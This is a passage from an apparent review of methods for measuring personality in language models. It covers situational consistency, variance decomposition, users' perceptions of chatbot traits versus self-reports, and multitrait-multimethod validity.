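Dey and colleagues then measured the distance between the distribution of trait scores and that of real people in each country, taken from a large questionnaire database. For Japan, the distance was 34.0 percent smaller with CulturalPersonas than with TRAIT when the options were fixed, but only 17.4 percent smaller with free text. The advantage over TRAIT was also smaller with free text in the other five countries, so results from one format don't carry over fully to the other.

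The scoring may cause part of that drop. A sentence usually resembles several neighboring options, so the program spreads its score over them and blurs differences that a single choice would show. More importantly, similar distributions don't imply similar answers. If a model picks the generous option in scenarios 1 to 50 and the selfish one in 51 to 100, but does the reverse in free text, the two distributions are identical even though the answers never agree. Researchers need to compare the pick and the text for each scenario.

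A free-text answer, like an interview answer, only describes conduct. Format matters even among questions, since the scenario items in Contreras's study ranked the 25 models differently from direct items. To compare the formats, researchers could give default assistants the same fifty situations as multiple-choice items, as open questions about what they would do, and as tasks with the problem hidden in the material. People who hadn't seen the test answers would rate the finished tasks. A developer could use the quicker multiple-choice test if the chosen options predicted those ratings, but if they predicted only the answers to the open questions, the test would measure how a model describes good conduct.

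## Whether a model shows the same traits in different situations

An average trait score can hide how behavior changes with the situation, as with the chatbot that was curt only in long coding sessions. Psychologists argued for decades about whether people's traits are consistent across situations, and researchers now apply the same arguments and statistics to language models.

### The person-situation debate

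In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May tested schoolchildren's honesty by giving them chances to cheat. According to Macmillan's textbook chapter *The Social–Cognitive Approach*, knowing whether a child cheated on a test barely helped predict whether the child would be honest elsewhere, such as when they could steal money.

According to W. W. Norton's *The Person-Situation Debate*, Walter Mischel's 1968 review of the field, *Personality and Assessment*, largely triggered the debate. Researchers had expected people to keep their rank across situations, so that the most conscientious child in arithmetic would also be near the top in the dining hall. But when they correlated people's scores in one situation with their scores in another, the correlations were low. Mischel later wrote that his conclusions were upsetting because he proposed that researchers had been looking in the wrong places.

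Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that researchers should average behavior over many situations before correlating it. If behavior in one situation correlates with behavior in another at only .20, then by the Spearman-Brown formula, the average over 20 situations correlates with the average over 20 others at $4/4.8 = .83$.

William Fleeson's *Toward a Structure- and Process-Integrated Trait as Density Distributions* (2001) describes a trait as a distribution of momentary behavior. In three studies, people reported on their behavior repeatedly over two to three weeks. The typical person regularly showed nearly every level of every trait, yet the centers of people's distributions were almost perfectly stable. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) puts the share of variance between people in such research at 20 to 40 percent, so most of the variation occurs within the same person.

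Mischel and Shoda (1995) object in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* that averaging loses information. They compare averages to climate statistics, which show that San Francisco is cooler than Los Angeles but don't explain the changing weather. In their view, personality also includes "if-then" patterns, such as being friendly when praised and hostile when warned.

Their evidence comes from a six-week summer camp for children aged 7 to 13, where observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours. They recorded behavior such as verbal aggression in five situations: a peer teased the child, a peer made friendly contact, or an adult praised, warned or punished the child. They compared each child with the average for each situation, which gave a profile of the child across the five situations. One child was more than two standard deviations above average in verbal aggression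 after an adult's warning, but below average when a peer was friendly. That child's profiles from two separate sets of occasions correlated at .89, and another child's correlated at .49. If the profiles reflected only random variation, the correlations would average zero across children, but two children chosen as illustrations don't show the average for the whole camp.

### A stable average, a stable order and a stable profile

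The debate involved three kinds of stability, and a model can have one without the others. The table gives invented agreeableness ratings for three chatbots.

| Situation | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user thanks the chatbot | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| The user makes small talk | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| The user criticizes an answer | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| The user insists on a mistake | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Mean | 3 | 2 | 3 |

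Models A and B both become less agreeable when the user is difficult, but A always scores one point higher. So their rank order never changes, even though neither model behaves the same way throughout. A and C have the same mean score, but C becomes more agreeable when the user is difficult. A developer who saw only the means would treat A and C as interchangeable, even though they handle complaints very differently.

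The table shows how well the chatbots' order holds across situations, but the researcher has to run new conversations to find out whether a chatbot's mean or profile is stable. Chatbot A's mean is stable if it is about 3 again, and its profile is stable if the chatbot again scores about 4 with pleasant users and 2 with difficult ones.

### Dividing up the variance

Researchers can separate these patterns by splitting each rating into parts. For model $m$ in situation $s$ on run $r$,

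$$X_{msr} = \mu + M_m + S_s + I_{ms} + e_{msr}.$$

As in the earlier formula for personas, $\mu$ is the overall mean and $M_m$ is the model's contribution. $S_s$ is the effect that the situation has on all models, the interaction $I_{ms}$ is the model's particular response to that situation, and $e_{msr}$ is the variation between repeats of the same test. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains the general framework, which estimates each source of error separately.

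Across situations A and B, differences between models account for 20 percent of the variation and the situation accounts for 80 percent, with no interaction. Across A and C, the interaction between model and situation accounts for all of the variation. But with only one rating of each model in each situation, this apparent interaction could also be noise. The researcher has to repeat each situation to tell an interaction from noise.

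Texts by the same persona can vary a lot. *The Chameleon's Limit* compared up to three texts from each persona on seven linguistic features. On average, differences between personas explained 50.5 percent of the variance for Qwen3-4B, the most consistent model, and 16.6 percent for MiniMax-M2-Her, the least consistent. The rest was variation between texts by the same persona.

The share of variance that the persona explains also depends on how much the situations differ. In the workday experiment by Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, every subject described a workday. Personas explained about 90 percent of the variance, and differences between repeated runs explained only about 7 percent. When Yost and colleagues varied the police scenarios, the persona explained about 3.7 percent of the variance in responses and the scenario about 39 percent. They call the persona figure a conservative lower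 bound because the remaining 57 percent includes interactions as well as noise. The personas in the workday study were also more extreme, which may explain part of the difference between the two results. Even so, a researcher who tests only one situation can easily mistake consistent behavior in that situation for a consistent trait.

### Mixed answers to five versions of one item

TRAIT, the scenario test by Lee and colleagues, has five situations for each personality description, so it offers a simple check of consistency. The team counted how often eight older models chose options high or low on the trait. The last column shows calculated results for a model that picks the high option 64 percent of the time, independently in each situation, a rate chosen to fit the agreeableness results.

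| Choices across the five situations | Agreeableness | Extraversion | Narcissism | Independent choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 11.7% | 13.9% | 61.2% | 11.3% |
| Four to one | 36.4% | 32.9% | 22.2% | 35.6% |
| Three to two | 51.9% | 53.1% | 16.6% | 53.1% |

For agreeableness and extraversion, the models split their answers as evenly as possible on over half of the descriptions. Lee and colleagues conclude that a model's personality depends heavily on the situation, as a person's behavior does. But the results expected from independent choices match the agreeableness column almost exactly, so the models' answers may have varied at random. Changing the order of the options changed a third of TRAIT answers. To show that the situations mattered, the researchers would have to repeat each item and find that a model consistently chooses the agreeable option in one situation and the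 disagreeable option in another.

The models were more consistent on narcissism, probably because they seldom chose narcissistic options. A model that chose them at random 10 percent of the time would still give five identical answers for 59 percent of the descriptions.

### The same persona in four conversations

*Personality Expression Across Contexts* used open conversation instead of set options. Each prompted agent was high or low on one Big Five trait, and it talked with an agent that had no assigned personality. There were four tasks:

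- In icebreaking, the agent answered three casual questions, such as what it liked to do in its free time.
- In negotiation, it played a buyer who wanted a refund from a seller who wanted a bad review removed.
- In the survival task, the two agents began with opposite rankings of five artworks to save from a fire and had to agree on one.
- In the empathy task, it responded to someone in distress, for example after failing an exam again.

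A trained classifier separated personas high in a trait from those low in it best in icebreaking, and less well in negotiation and survival. A judge model that was told what the task was found clear differences in icebreaking and survival, and weaker ones in negotiation and empathy. The two methods disagree about survival, perhaps because an agent can show a trait through what it argues for without using words that the classifier associates with the trait.

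Word counts hardly changed between the four tasks, even though these ranged from small talk to a dispute over money. In every task, positive emotion words made up 10.3 or 10.4 percent of the text from highly agreeable agents and 4.6 or 4.7 percent of the text from disagreeable ones. The counts show that the agents followed their prompts, but they are almost no use for studying how the agents adapted.

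The decisions are more informative. Highly agreeable buyers gave up more than 40 percent of the refund by the end, while disagreeable ones gave up less than 10 percent. In the survival task, agreeable agents reached agreement 90 percent of the time and disagreeable ones 70 percent. Highly neurotic agents never reached agreement in the negotiation but did so in 90 percent of survival tasks. Agents low on neuroticism reached agreement in 10 percent of negotiations and 30 percent of survival tasks. This reversal could be an if-then pattern, but it could also be partly chance, since all the rates are multiples of 10 percent and may come from as few as ten dialogues each.

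The paper interprets the variation as coherent adaptation, in line with Whole Trait Theory, which combines Fleeson's distributions with an explanation of why people react differently to situations (Fleeson and Jayawickreme, 2014, *Whole Trait Theory*). In every task, the agents mostly differed in the prompted direction. But the paper doesn't test whether an agent's profile repeats in new negotiations and new survival tasks. Mischel and Shoda tested for this kind of repetition in children.

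### Retaking a questionnaire after a divorce

In *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured shifts over a wider range of contexts, but with self-reports. They gave models a Big Five questionnaire, asked them to imagine being in one of six places, such as a bar or workplace, or going through one of six life events, such as marriage or unemployment, and then gave them the questionnaire again. They tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-OSS-120b. They also tested AutoGen and CAMEL, two agent frameworks that add software for carrying out tasks, both running on GPT-4o-mini. In total, they collected 39,240 trait records.

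Divorce had large effects on trait scores, which go up to 60. GPT-4o-mini's extraversion fell by 10.3 points and its neuroticism rose by 11.6, while Claude's agreeableness and conscientiousness each fell by more than 12. A new relationship raised Gemini's extraversion by up to 9.3 points. The software around a model also affected its scores. In several places, AutoGen's conscientiousness dropped by nearly 20 points, while that of GPT-4o-mini on its own typically dropped by about 2.

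The second prompt told the models to immerse themselves fully in the situation and suggested that the situation might influence their answers. A default assistant isn't married, so telling it "you are going through a divorce" assigns it a persona, and the shifts in its answers show what models associate with people going through a divorce. It would be better to study how an assistant's behavior depends on context by having a user who is going through a divorce ask it for help.

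Yu and colleagues report that models often change far more than people do, but their figures don't support a clear comparison. For life events, the average coefficients are .05 to .11 for people, .07 to .11 for Claude and .90 to 6.27 for Gemini. Claude's coefficient for divorce is .07, which can't be on the same scale as a drop of more than 12 points. For places, the human coefficients (.32 to .80) are larger than the models' (.02 to .08). The human figures also come from earlier studies of people who had actually changed jobs, married or gone out.

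Repeated questionnaires gave fairly stable scores within each context. For Claude, the reliability of a single run was .87 without a scenario and .79 with one. This suggests the shifts are not just noise. However, the researchers automatically reran tests with low reliability, which makes the scores look more stable.

### A salesperson in English and Japanese

*Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* separates the effects of a trait prompt from those of other instructions. GPT-5.2 played a chat partner, or a salesperson or customer in an electronics shop. Its prompt either named no trait or assigned it a high level of one, and asked for an emotional style, a rational style or no particular style. The researchers generated 1,080 ten-turn dialogues in each language, and Gemini 2.5 Flash rated them.

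The table shows how much of the variance in the English ratings each factor explained. The last column shows the remaining variance, which reflects differences between dialogues with identical prompts.

| Rated trait | Trait prompt | Role | Style | All interactions | Repeated dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 31% | 25% | 4% | 21% | 20% |
| Conscientiousness | 7% | 9% | 41% | 19% | 24% |
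| Extraversion | 21% | 19% | 27% | 8% | 24% |
| Agreeableness | 12% | 7% | 40% | 8% | 32% |
| Neuroticism | 68% | 8% | 5% | 12% | 7% |

Even without a trait prompt, the salesperson and the customer came across as more conscientious and less open than the chat partner, as one would expect in a conversation about buying a microwave. The effect of the openness prompt also depended on the role, and this interaction explained 14 percent of the variance.

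Style had the largest effect on conscientiousness and agreeableness, but it is a questionable example of a situation, because a prompt that asks for expressions "as emotional as possible" directly tells the model how to sound, much as a trait prompt does. The 41 percent for conscientiousness may therefore reflect how the judge interprets a rational tone more than how careful GPT-5.2 is in different circumstances.

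English and Japanese dialogues got similar ratings. The typical difference between the two languages was 0.30 points for agreeableness and 0.50 for neuroticism, on a five-point scale. Two judge models rating the same English dialogues differed by 0.27 to 0.57 points, depending on the trait. The difference between languages was clearly larger than the difference between judges only for neuroticism. The judge also rated the Japanese text using an English prompt, so it may have missed how worry or warmth is expressed in Japanese.

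### A missing trait or ordinary sensitivity

If a chatbot's agreeableness changes with the task, a skeptic would argue that it has no agreeableness of its own and that its score reflects the prompt rather than the model. A defender would reply that people change even more between situations, and that a good assistant should sound different in a refund dispute than in small talk.

Constant behavior is too strict a standard for a trait. *From Representations to Behaviors* (Zhang, Wang and Su, 2026) cites the psychologist Gordon Allport's idea that different acts can serve the same function. An agreeable person may reassure a friend in one situation and accept a compromise in another. Zhang, Wang and Su looked for what such different acts have in common inside a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. One internal feature was active for 347 of 500 descriptions of highly conscientious behavior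 and 31 of 500 descriptions of careless behavior, and the gap remained after they reworded the descriptions. They report that strengthening or weakening such features changed the model's choices across TRAIT's situations in the expected direction. This is evidence that the model represents traits in a general way, but it doesn't show that the model normally has a stable level of any of them.

Too little variation can also be suspicious. According to *Personas Are Not People* (2026), *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* found that models with personas don't adjust to changes in context as people do. In the GPT-5.2 study, the chat partner with a neuroticism prompt got the maximum neuroticism rating under every style. Anxious people have calm moments, so this looks more like a caricature than a trait. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*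 (2026) also questions whether consistent answers reflect the trait a test is meant to measure.

The skeptic's reading would gain support if scores changed as much between identical runs as between situations, if harmless rewording changed them as much as a new task did, or if models' averages over one set of situations failed to predict their averages over another. If the defender is right, models will mostly keep their order across situations, as A and B do, or each will show the same profile again with new examples of the same situations. If the profiles repeat but the order changes, as with A and C, the models have real dispositions that a single trait score describes badly.

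For prompted personas, the evidence favors consistent traits across situations. Personas prompted to be high or low in a trait usually remained distinguishable across tasks, though a prompt that stays in place throughout the conversation can easily produce that result. For default assistants, the question is still open. The dialogue studies with assigned traits compared personas of one model rather than different models, and *PTCBENCH* compared default models only through self-reports. A study could settle the question by putting many default assistants through the same varied tasks, several times each.

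### How many situations a sample needs

Once researchers have estimated the variance components, they can calculate how many situations and repetitions they need. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) does this for audits of the brands that models recommend. For ranking models that all face the same $n_s$ situations, with $n_r$ runs of each, the reliability of the mean is

$$G = \frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2+\sigma_I^2/n_s+\sigma_e^2/(n_s n_r)}.$$

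A situation's general effect doesn't change how models compare, because it raises or lowers every model's score equally. Repeating the same situations reduces only the noise, while adding new ones also reduces the interaction between model and situation.

If default assistants' true means have a standard deviation of 0.30 points, the value used earlier to calculate the number of human raters, the model variance is .09. This example also assumes variances of .36 for situations, .18 for the interaction between model and situation, and .27 for noise. Fifty runs of one situation then give a reliability of only .33, but one run of each of fifty situations gives .91. Twenty situations are enough to reach .80, or five if the subjects are personas with a standard deviation of 0.65 points. The scenario answers in Yost and colleagues' study would require 62 scenarios to reach .80 if all the unexplained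 variance counts as error.

Estimating how agreeable one model is across all situations requires more situations, because each situation's general effect now counts as error. With the same invented values, the mean over 50 situations has a 95 percent interval of about ±0.25 points. Narrowing the interval to ±0.10 takes about 310 situations.

These calculations assume that the situations are a random sample of those that arise when the model is in use. Fifty conversations about microwaves cover only a few kinds of situation, even if each is about a different microwave. Mischel and Shoda defined situations by what happened between people rather than by place or activity. A chatbot study could do the same by sampling users who thank the assistant, criticize it, repeat a question or insist on a mistake, in both coding and small talk. With ten such types and ten different examples of each, a researcher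 could compute the mean over all hundred conversations, then test whether the profile across types is consistent by comparing five examples of each type with the other five.

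## The personality that users perceive in chatbots and voice assistants

People bring their own situations to a chatbot and form an impression of it as they use it, for example that it is patient or smug. Perceived personality is the set of traits that people attribute to a system after using it, regardless of what produces the impression. Researchers measure it by having people use the system and then rate it, often on the same form that an outside reader of transcripts would fill in.

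Unlike people who read transcripts, users take part in the conversation, so they influence the behavior they rate. They also want something from it, and a user who didn't get a refund may rate the chatbot as less tactful than a reader would. Users may hear a voice or see a name, which a transcript can leave out. But they also know what they meant by a question, and after a few weeks they may find out whether the advice was good.

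If two users disagree about a chatbot's personality, they may have judged the same behavior differently, or the chatbot may have behaved differently toward them. Researchers can check by giving both transcripts to the same outside readers. If the readers' ratings of the two transcripts differ as much as the users' ratings did, a difference in the chatbot's behavior probably caused the disagreement.

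### Dominant and submissive computers

People perceived personality in computers before language models existed. In *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?* (Nass, Moon and colleagues, 1995), 48 people worked on a desert survival exercise with a computer whose replies were all written in advance. Both versions of the computer gave the same information, but the "dominant" one used confident assertions and commands and always went first, while the "submissive" one used questions and suggestions, expressed little confidence and always went second. In an invented example, the dominant version might write "Keep the mirror" and the submissive version "Could the mirror be useful?"

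A personality test had classified half of the participants as dominant and half as submissive. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two computers, and the participants rated it afterward on paper questionnaires.

Participants rated the dominant computer as clearly more dominant. Judging by the reported test statistic, the computer's style accounted for roughly a quarter of the variation in these ratings, once the other factors are set aside. The two versions did not differ significantly in rated warmth or competence, although 48 people are too few to rule out a modest difference.

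Participants whose own personality matched the computer's rated it as warmer and more competent, and they were more satisfied with the interaction and with their own performance. The match accounted for about a fifth of the variation in rated competence, nearly as much as the computer's style accounted for in rated dominance. Since the computer gave everyone the same information, this difference in rated competence came from the pairing of user and style. A chatbot's average rating therefore depends partly on who its users are. A hesitant chatbot, for example, may seem more competent to a mostly submissive group than to a different one.

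### Ten dimensions for voice assistants

Völkel, Schoedel and colleagues (2020), in *Developing a Personality Model for Speech-based Conversational Agents Using the Psycholexical Approach*, cite a study in which people liked and trusted a voice assistant more when its personality matched their own. They also point out that researchers in this field had nearly always used trait models made for people, and that nobody had checked whether these models suit machines.

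The Big Five came from the psycholexical method, which assumes that people notice how others differ and that words for the important differences end up in the language. In the 1930s, Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert collected 17,953 such terms from a dictionary. Later researchers removed the rare, vague and redundant ones, and Lewis Goldberg eventually reduced the list to 339 adjectives. People rated themselves or others on such lists, and researchers looked for adjectives whose ratings rose and fell together.

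The usual technique for finding them is factor analysis. It treats the rating that user $u$ gives on adjective $a$ as

$$x_{ua} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\lambda_{ak}f_{uk} + e_{ua},$$

where $f_{uk}$ is the position of that user's impression on dimension $k$, $\lambda_{ak}$ is how strongly the adjective reflects the dimension, and $e_{ua}$ is the remainder. If people who call an assistant "kind" also tend to call it "polite" and "friendly", one dimension can account for all three words. The researcher looks for a small number of dimensions that reproduces the correlations among all the adjectives.

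Völkel and colleagues applied the method to voice assistants. They collected adjectives from three sources:

- In an online survey, 135 people each gave five adjectives for an assistant of their choice, which produced 228 different words.
- In a laboratory, 30 people carried out seven tasks each with Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant, such as playing a song, and described each one in an interview. This produced 176 words, 110 of which were not in the survey.
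- A text analysis of 30,000 online reviews of Alexa, Google Assistant and Microsoft's Cortana produced 383 words.

"Helpful" was the most common word in both the survey, where 34 percent of people used it, and the laboratory, where 90 percent did. "Friendly" came second in both. People also used words that aren't in the lists of words for describing humans, such as "robotic", "inhuman" and "impersonal".

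The researchers added Goldberg's adjectives and reduced the total to 349. Then 744 people rated Alexa, Google Assistant or Siri on all of them. The factor analysis produced ten dimensions, which differed from the Big Five in both number and content. This is good evidence that a Big Five questionnaire leaves out part of what users notice. For example, a user who mainly notices that an assistant sounds robotic has no obvious place to record that on a scale for extraversion or neuroticism.

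The ten dimensions found in ratings of three assistants are weaker evidence about how assistants differ from one another. The average ratings of three assistants can differ along at most two independent dimensions, just as three points always lie in a plane. At least eight of the ten dimensions must therefore come from differences among the users, who had different experiences with the same product and different opinions of it. In research on people, the raters describe many different individuals. A comparable study of chatbots would need ratings of dozens of systems to separate the dimensions on which chatbots differ from those on which their users differ.

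The ten dimensions may also not fit chatbots that run on language models. In 2020, people mostly gave voice assistants short commands. People use different adjectives for an assistant that plays the wrong song than for a chatbot that argues with them about an essay. Researchers can test whether the dimensions fit by collecting new adjectives from chatbot users, who may well include some that describe flattery.

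### Five hundred chatbots with one user each

*Can LLM “Self-report”?* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2024; revised August 2025) is the largest comparison of self-report with users' impressions covered here, and it used the Big Five. The researchers created 500 chatbots from GPT-4o. Each prompt set one trait to high or low with five adjectives, such as "extremely kind" and "extremely honest", and left the other four traits open. The researchers used ten sets of adjectives for each level of each trait and combined each set with five tasks: interviewing a job applicant, helping a public employee with problems at work, supporting someone in distress, planning a trip and explaining a difficult topic.

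They recruited 500 people through Prolific, one for each chatbot. Each person worked on the task with their chatbot for eight or nine turns on average, then rated its personality on a 15-item Big Five questionnaire and filled in another about the user experience. The chatbots rated themselves on the same 15 items and on two longer questionnaires.

The three self-report questionnaires agreed very well with each other, with average correlations of .85 to .88, but much less with the users' ratings. In the table, the first two columns of scores are averages over the five tasks for chatbots prompted to have a high or low level of the trait. The last column gives the correlation between self-report and users' ratings, averaged over the three questionnaires.

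| Trait | Self-report, high and low prompt | Users' rating, high and low prompt | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 4.86 and 1.22 | 4.00 and 3.27 | .20 |
| Agreeableness | 4.87 and 1.50 | 4.11 and 1.69 | .58 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.82 and 1.14 | 4.15 and 3.54 | .25 |
| Neuroticism | 4.87 and 1.06 | 2.76 and 1.79 | .33 |
| Openness | 4.88 and 1.33 | 3.75 and 3.27 | .23 |

Users noticed every trait on average, rating chatbots prompted to be high in it above those prompted to be low. But except for agreeableness, the ratings differed by less than 1 point, while the chatbots' self-reports differed by more than 3.5. This contrast is largely because the model answered the questionnaire with its persona in the prompt, as in Huang and Hadfi's experiment, while in the conversation it also had to plan a trip.

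The neuroticism designed into the chatbots came across especially weakly. Users gave even the chatbots with an extremely neurotic persona an average neuroticism rating of 2.76, below the midpoint of the scale. Zou and colleagues suspect that language models suppress anxious behavior while working on a task. Users still rated the neurotic chatbots 0.97 points higher than the other group, the second-largest gap in the table.

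The task also mattered. For agreeableness, the correlation between self-report and users' ratings stayed between .54 and .60 in all five tasks. For conscientiousness, it was .47 in public service and .39 in travel planning, but .03 in guided learning and −.03 in social support. Zou and colleagues suggest that close attention to details or rules could put people off in a supportive conversation. But with 100 chatbots per task, the 95 percent interval for the −.03 runs from about −.23 to .17, so it is best read as no relationship and doesn't need a special explanation. Users rated the conscientious chatbots 3.93 in this task and the careless ones 3.97. Comforting someone offers few chances to be careless, so accurate judgment fails at Funder's first step.

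### Why the correlations are so low

The correlations in the table understate how well users recognized a trait that the prompt had set. They appear to cover all 500 chatbots, because the average agreeableness rating in that analysis is 3.80, while the chatbots with an agreeableness prompt average 2.90. For each trait, 400 of the 500 chatbots had no instruction about it, so their self-reports on it depended on what GPT-4o inferred from adjectives about a different trait. Such inferences were common, as self-reported agreeableness and openness correlated at .51 to .67 although no prompt set both.

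Without those 400, the correlations between prompted level and users' ratings can be roughly calculated from the published means and standard deviations. Among the 100 chatbots with a prompt for the trait, they are about .8 for agreeableness, .5 for neuroticism, .4 for extraversion, and .3 for conscientiousness and openness. The first three are clearly higher than in the table, and the last two are only a little higher.

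Each chatbot had only one user, which lowers the correlations further and means the study can't show how reliable a single user's rating is. If the reliability of that rating is .30 and that of the questionnaire is .90, random error reduces a correlation to 52 percent of its true value. Without that error, the correlations for extraversion, openness, conscientiousness and neuroticism would be about .38, .44, .48 and .64. Even then, self-report would be a mediocre substitute for asking users, though it would have some value.

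Another result gives a better estimate for agreeableness. Zou and colleagues trained a copy of GPT-4o on 80 percent of the transcripts and their users' ratings, then had it predict the ratings for the remaining 100 conversations. Its predictions correlated with the actual ratings at .77 for agreeableness, .52 for conscientiousness, .40 for neuroticism, .32 for openness and .28 for extraversion. Apart from chance, no measure can correlate with a rating more strongly than the square root of that rating's reliability, so a single user's agreeableness rating must have a reliability of about $.77^2 = .59$ or more. This puts the error-free correlation between self-report and users' ratings at about .80 or less.

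The trained judge did better than self-report on agreeableness and conscientiousness. With 100 conversations, its lead on the other traits could be due to chance. The judge also had the advantage of learning from other users' ratings how people use this form, for instance that they rarely call a chatbot neurotic. The result still shows that transcripts contain information about users' impressions that the self-reports lack.

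A better design would give each chatbot several users. The human study cost about 1,092 dollars, or a little over 2 dollars per person, so the same money would pay for ten people to use each of 50 chatbots. By the Spearman-Brown formula, averaging ten users' ratings would raise a reliability of .30 to .81. The correlations would be less precise because they would rest on only 50 chatbots, but unreliable ratings would lower them much less. The researchers could also measure how much users disagree about the same chatbot, which they can't do with the original design.

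### What users' ratings have to do with their experience

Companies give chatbots a personality partly to make them pleasant to use, so Zou and colleagues also tested whether the trait scores predict user experience. Users' ratings of the chatbots' traits did, most strongly in travel planning, where user experience correlated with perceived conscientiousness at .76, agreeableness at .71 and neuroticism at −.55. In guided learning, no trait had a correlation above .24. The chatbots' self-reports barely predicted user experience, with a highest correlation of .19, for agreeableness in social support.

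This comparison favors the users' ratings over the chatbot's self-reports, because the same person rated the personality and the experience within a few minutes. A user who is delighted with an itinerary will probably give the chatbot high marks on both forms, but that delight can't affect the chatbot's self-reports.

The published figures allow a rough check on how much the halo effect matters. In travel planning, self-reported agreeableness correlated with perceived agreeableness at .60, and perceived agreeableness correlated with user experience at .71. If the designed agreeableness improved the experience only by making the chatbot seem more agreeable, self-report should correlate with user experience at about $.60 \times .71 = .43$. The observed correlation was .08. Either most of the .71 comes from a general good or bad impression, or something else about the disagreeable trip planners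 compensated for their disagreeableness. In social support, the same calculation gives $.58 \times .33 = .19$, which matches the observed value, so making the chatbot more agreeable may really have improved the experience there.

If one group of users rated the personality and another rated the experience, that would remove the halo effect, but their ratings could still be correlated because both groups noticed the same quality, such as good itineraries.

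### Whether a user can be wrong

When a user reports that a chatbot seemed warm, the rating describes the user's own impression, so no transcript can refute it. But people often want to conclude from such ratings that the chatbot will treat the next user kindly or check its facts, and a user can easily be mistaken about that.

Which measure matters depends on the purpose. If a product team wants its assistant to seem friendly, users' ratings measure that directly, while a self-report or a psychologist's reading of the transcript can only predict those ratings. For someone who wants to know how the assistant will act, the same ratings are evidence that may be biased. In the 1995 experiment, for example, matched users rated the same information as more competent, which accurately reflected their impressions but was poor evidence about the computer.

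In an invented example, a user asks a voice assistant for travelers whether a passport that expires in four months is acceptable for a trip to a country that requires six. The assistant answers in a warm voice, "You're all set. Have a wonderful time!" The user, who doesn't know the rule, rates the assistant 4.7 for agreeableness and 4.4 for conscientiousness. An auditor who compares fifty of its answers with the official rules finds that fifteen are wrong.

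The 4.7 rating is a success for the designers, and it probably predicts that other users will find the voice friendly. It doesn't measure whether the assistant would give a traveler unwelcome news, which many people would consider part of being kind. The 4.4 for conscientiousness is wrong as a prediction of careful work. In Brunswik's terms, the user relied on the voice, a cue with little or no ecological validity for accuracy.

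Researchers could test this by combining a warm or a flat voice with careful or careless advice and assigning users to the four versions at random. Suppose the average conscientiousness ratings are as follows:

| | Careful advice | Careless advice |
|---|---|---|
| Warm voice | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| Flat voice | 3.9 | 3.7 |

Changing the assistant's voice shifts its rating by 0.7 points, compared with 0.2 for changing its advice. The careless assistant with the warm voice is rated higher than the careful one with the flat voice. Averaging ratings from more users wouldn't correct this error, because the users share it.

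Such results would also give a product team the wrong incentive if its goal is a high rating for conscientiousness. Making the voice warmer would be easier than improving the advice and would raise the rating more. Once the team had tuned the voice this way, the rating would be an even weaker indicator of the quality of the advice. For a trait like conscientiousness, a sensible team would want users' impressions to match the assistant's behavior, so it would have to measure both.

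An outside reader wouldn't be misled by the voice, but would need to know the passport rule to notice the mistake, which the user will discover at the airport. Users who rate an assistant right after a short conversation, as in Zou and colleagues' study, are like strangers, while people who have relied on one for months are closer to the colleagues whose ratings predicted job performance. A researcher could ask the same travelers to rate the assistants again after the trip. If the conscientiousness ratings fall sharply for the careless assistant but not for the careful one, the later ratings are better evidence of how each gives advice. Travelers who never needed the advice will have learned nothing new, so the researcher should report their ratings separately.

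## Do the methods agree with one another and with questionnaires?

Users' ratings of a chatbot may match its self-report because both reflect the same trait, or because a pleasant tone raises both scores, whatever trait is being measured. A single correlation can't distinguish these explanations. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several traits with several methods and examining all the correlations together, in a table they called a multitrait-multimethod matrix.

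### How to read the matrix

In an invented example, a researcher measures the agreeableness and conscientiousness of a hundred chatbots, once by self-report and once by human ratings of their replies. The values in parentheses are the reliabilities of the four scores.

| | Agreeableness, self-report | Conscientiousness, self-report | Agreeableness, ratings | Conscientiousness, ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
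| Agreeableness, self-report | (.92) | | | |
| Conscientiousness, self-report | .65 | (.90) | | |
| Agreeableness, ratings | .40 | .25 | (.75) | |
| Conscientiousness, ratings | .22 | .35 | .50 | (.70) |

The correlations of .40 and .35 each compare two measures of the same trait. Campbell and Fiske's criteria for these values include the following:

1. They should be clearly greater than zero. With a hundred chatbots, both are.
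2. They should exceed the correlations between different traits measured by different methods, which are .25 and .22 here. They do.
3. They should exceed the correlations between different traits measured by the same method, which are .65 and .50. They don't.

A chatbot's self-rated agreeableness therefore predicts its self-rated conscientiousness better than it predicts how agreeable people find the chatbot. If the two traits really went together that closely, the correlations across methods would probably be higher than .25 and .22. Much of the .65 correlation is probably method variance, which comes from how the researcher measured the traits.

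Method variance can also look like agreement between methods. In simplified form, the score for trait $t$ from method $m$ is

$$X_{tm} = T_t + H_m + e_{tm},$$

where $T_t$ is the trait, $H_m$ is a habit that affects every score from that method, such as describing oneself favorably, and $e_{tm}$ is random error. Suppose the trait accounts for 30 percent of the variance in self-report scores, the habit for 50 percent and error for 20 percent. If the same models answer a second questionnaire with the same habit, the two scores for one trait will correlate at $.30 + .50 = .80$. That looks like excellent convergent validity, but the scores for two unrelated traits will also correlate at .50. Human ratings that don't share the habit, and in which the trait accounts for 60 percent of the variance, will correlate with the self-reports at only $\sqrt{.30 \times .60} = .42$.

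### Two questionnaires are hardly two methods

Serapio-García and colleagues built such a matrix from their two Big Five questionnaires. The model answers both by rating statements on a five-point scale, so a habit in rating statements affects the scores on both. The researchers also used the same prompt variations for the two questionnaires. If one variation raised agreeableness scores on the first, it probably raised them on the second too, and the matrix would show this as agreement between the questionnaires.

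In the published averages for GPT-3.5 Turbo, scales for the same trait on different questionnaires correlated at .84, and scales for different traits correlated .28 lower, at about .56. For GPT-4o, the same subtraction gives $.90 - .48 = .42$. The Big Five are only weakly correlated in people, so correlations of this size suggest a shared answering habit, or biographies that make a character seem generally likable or unlikable.

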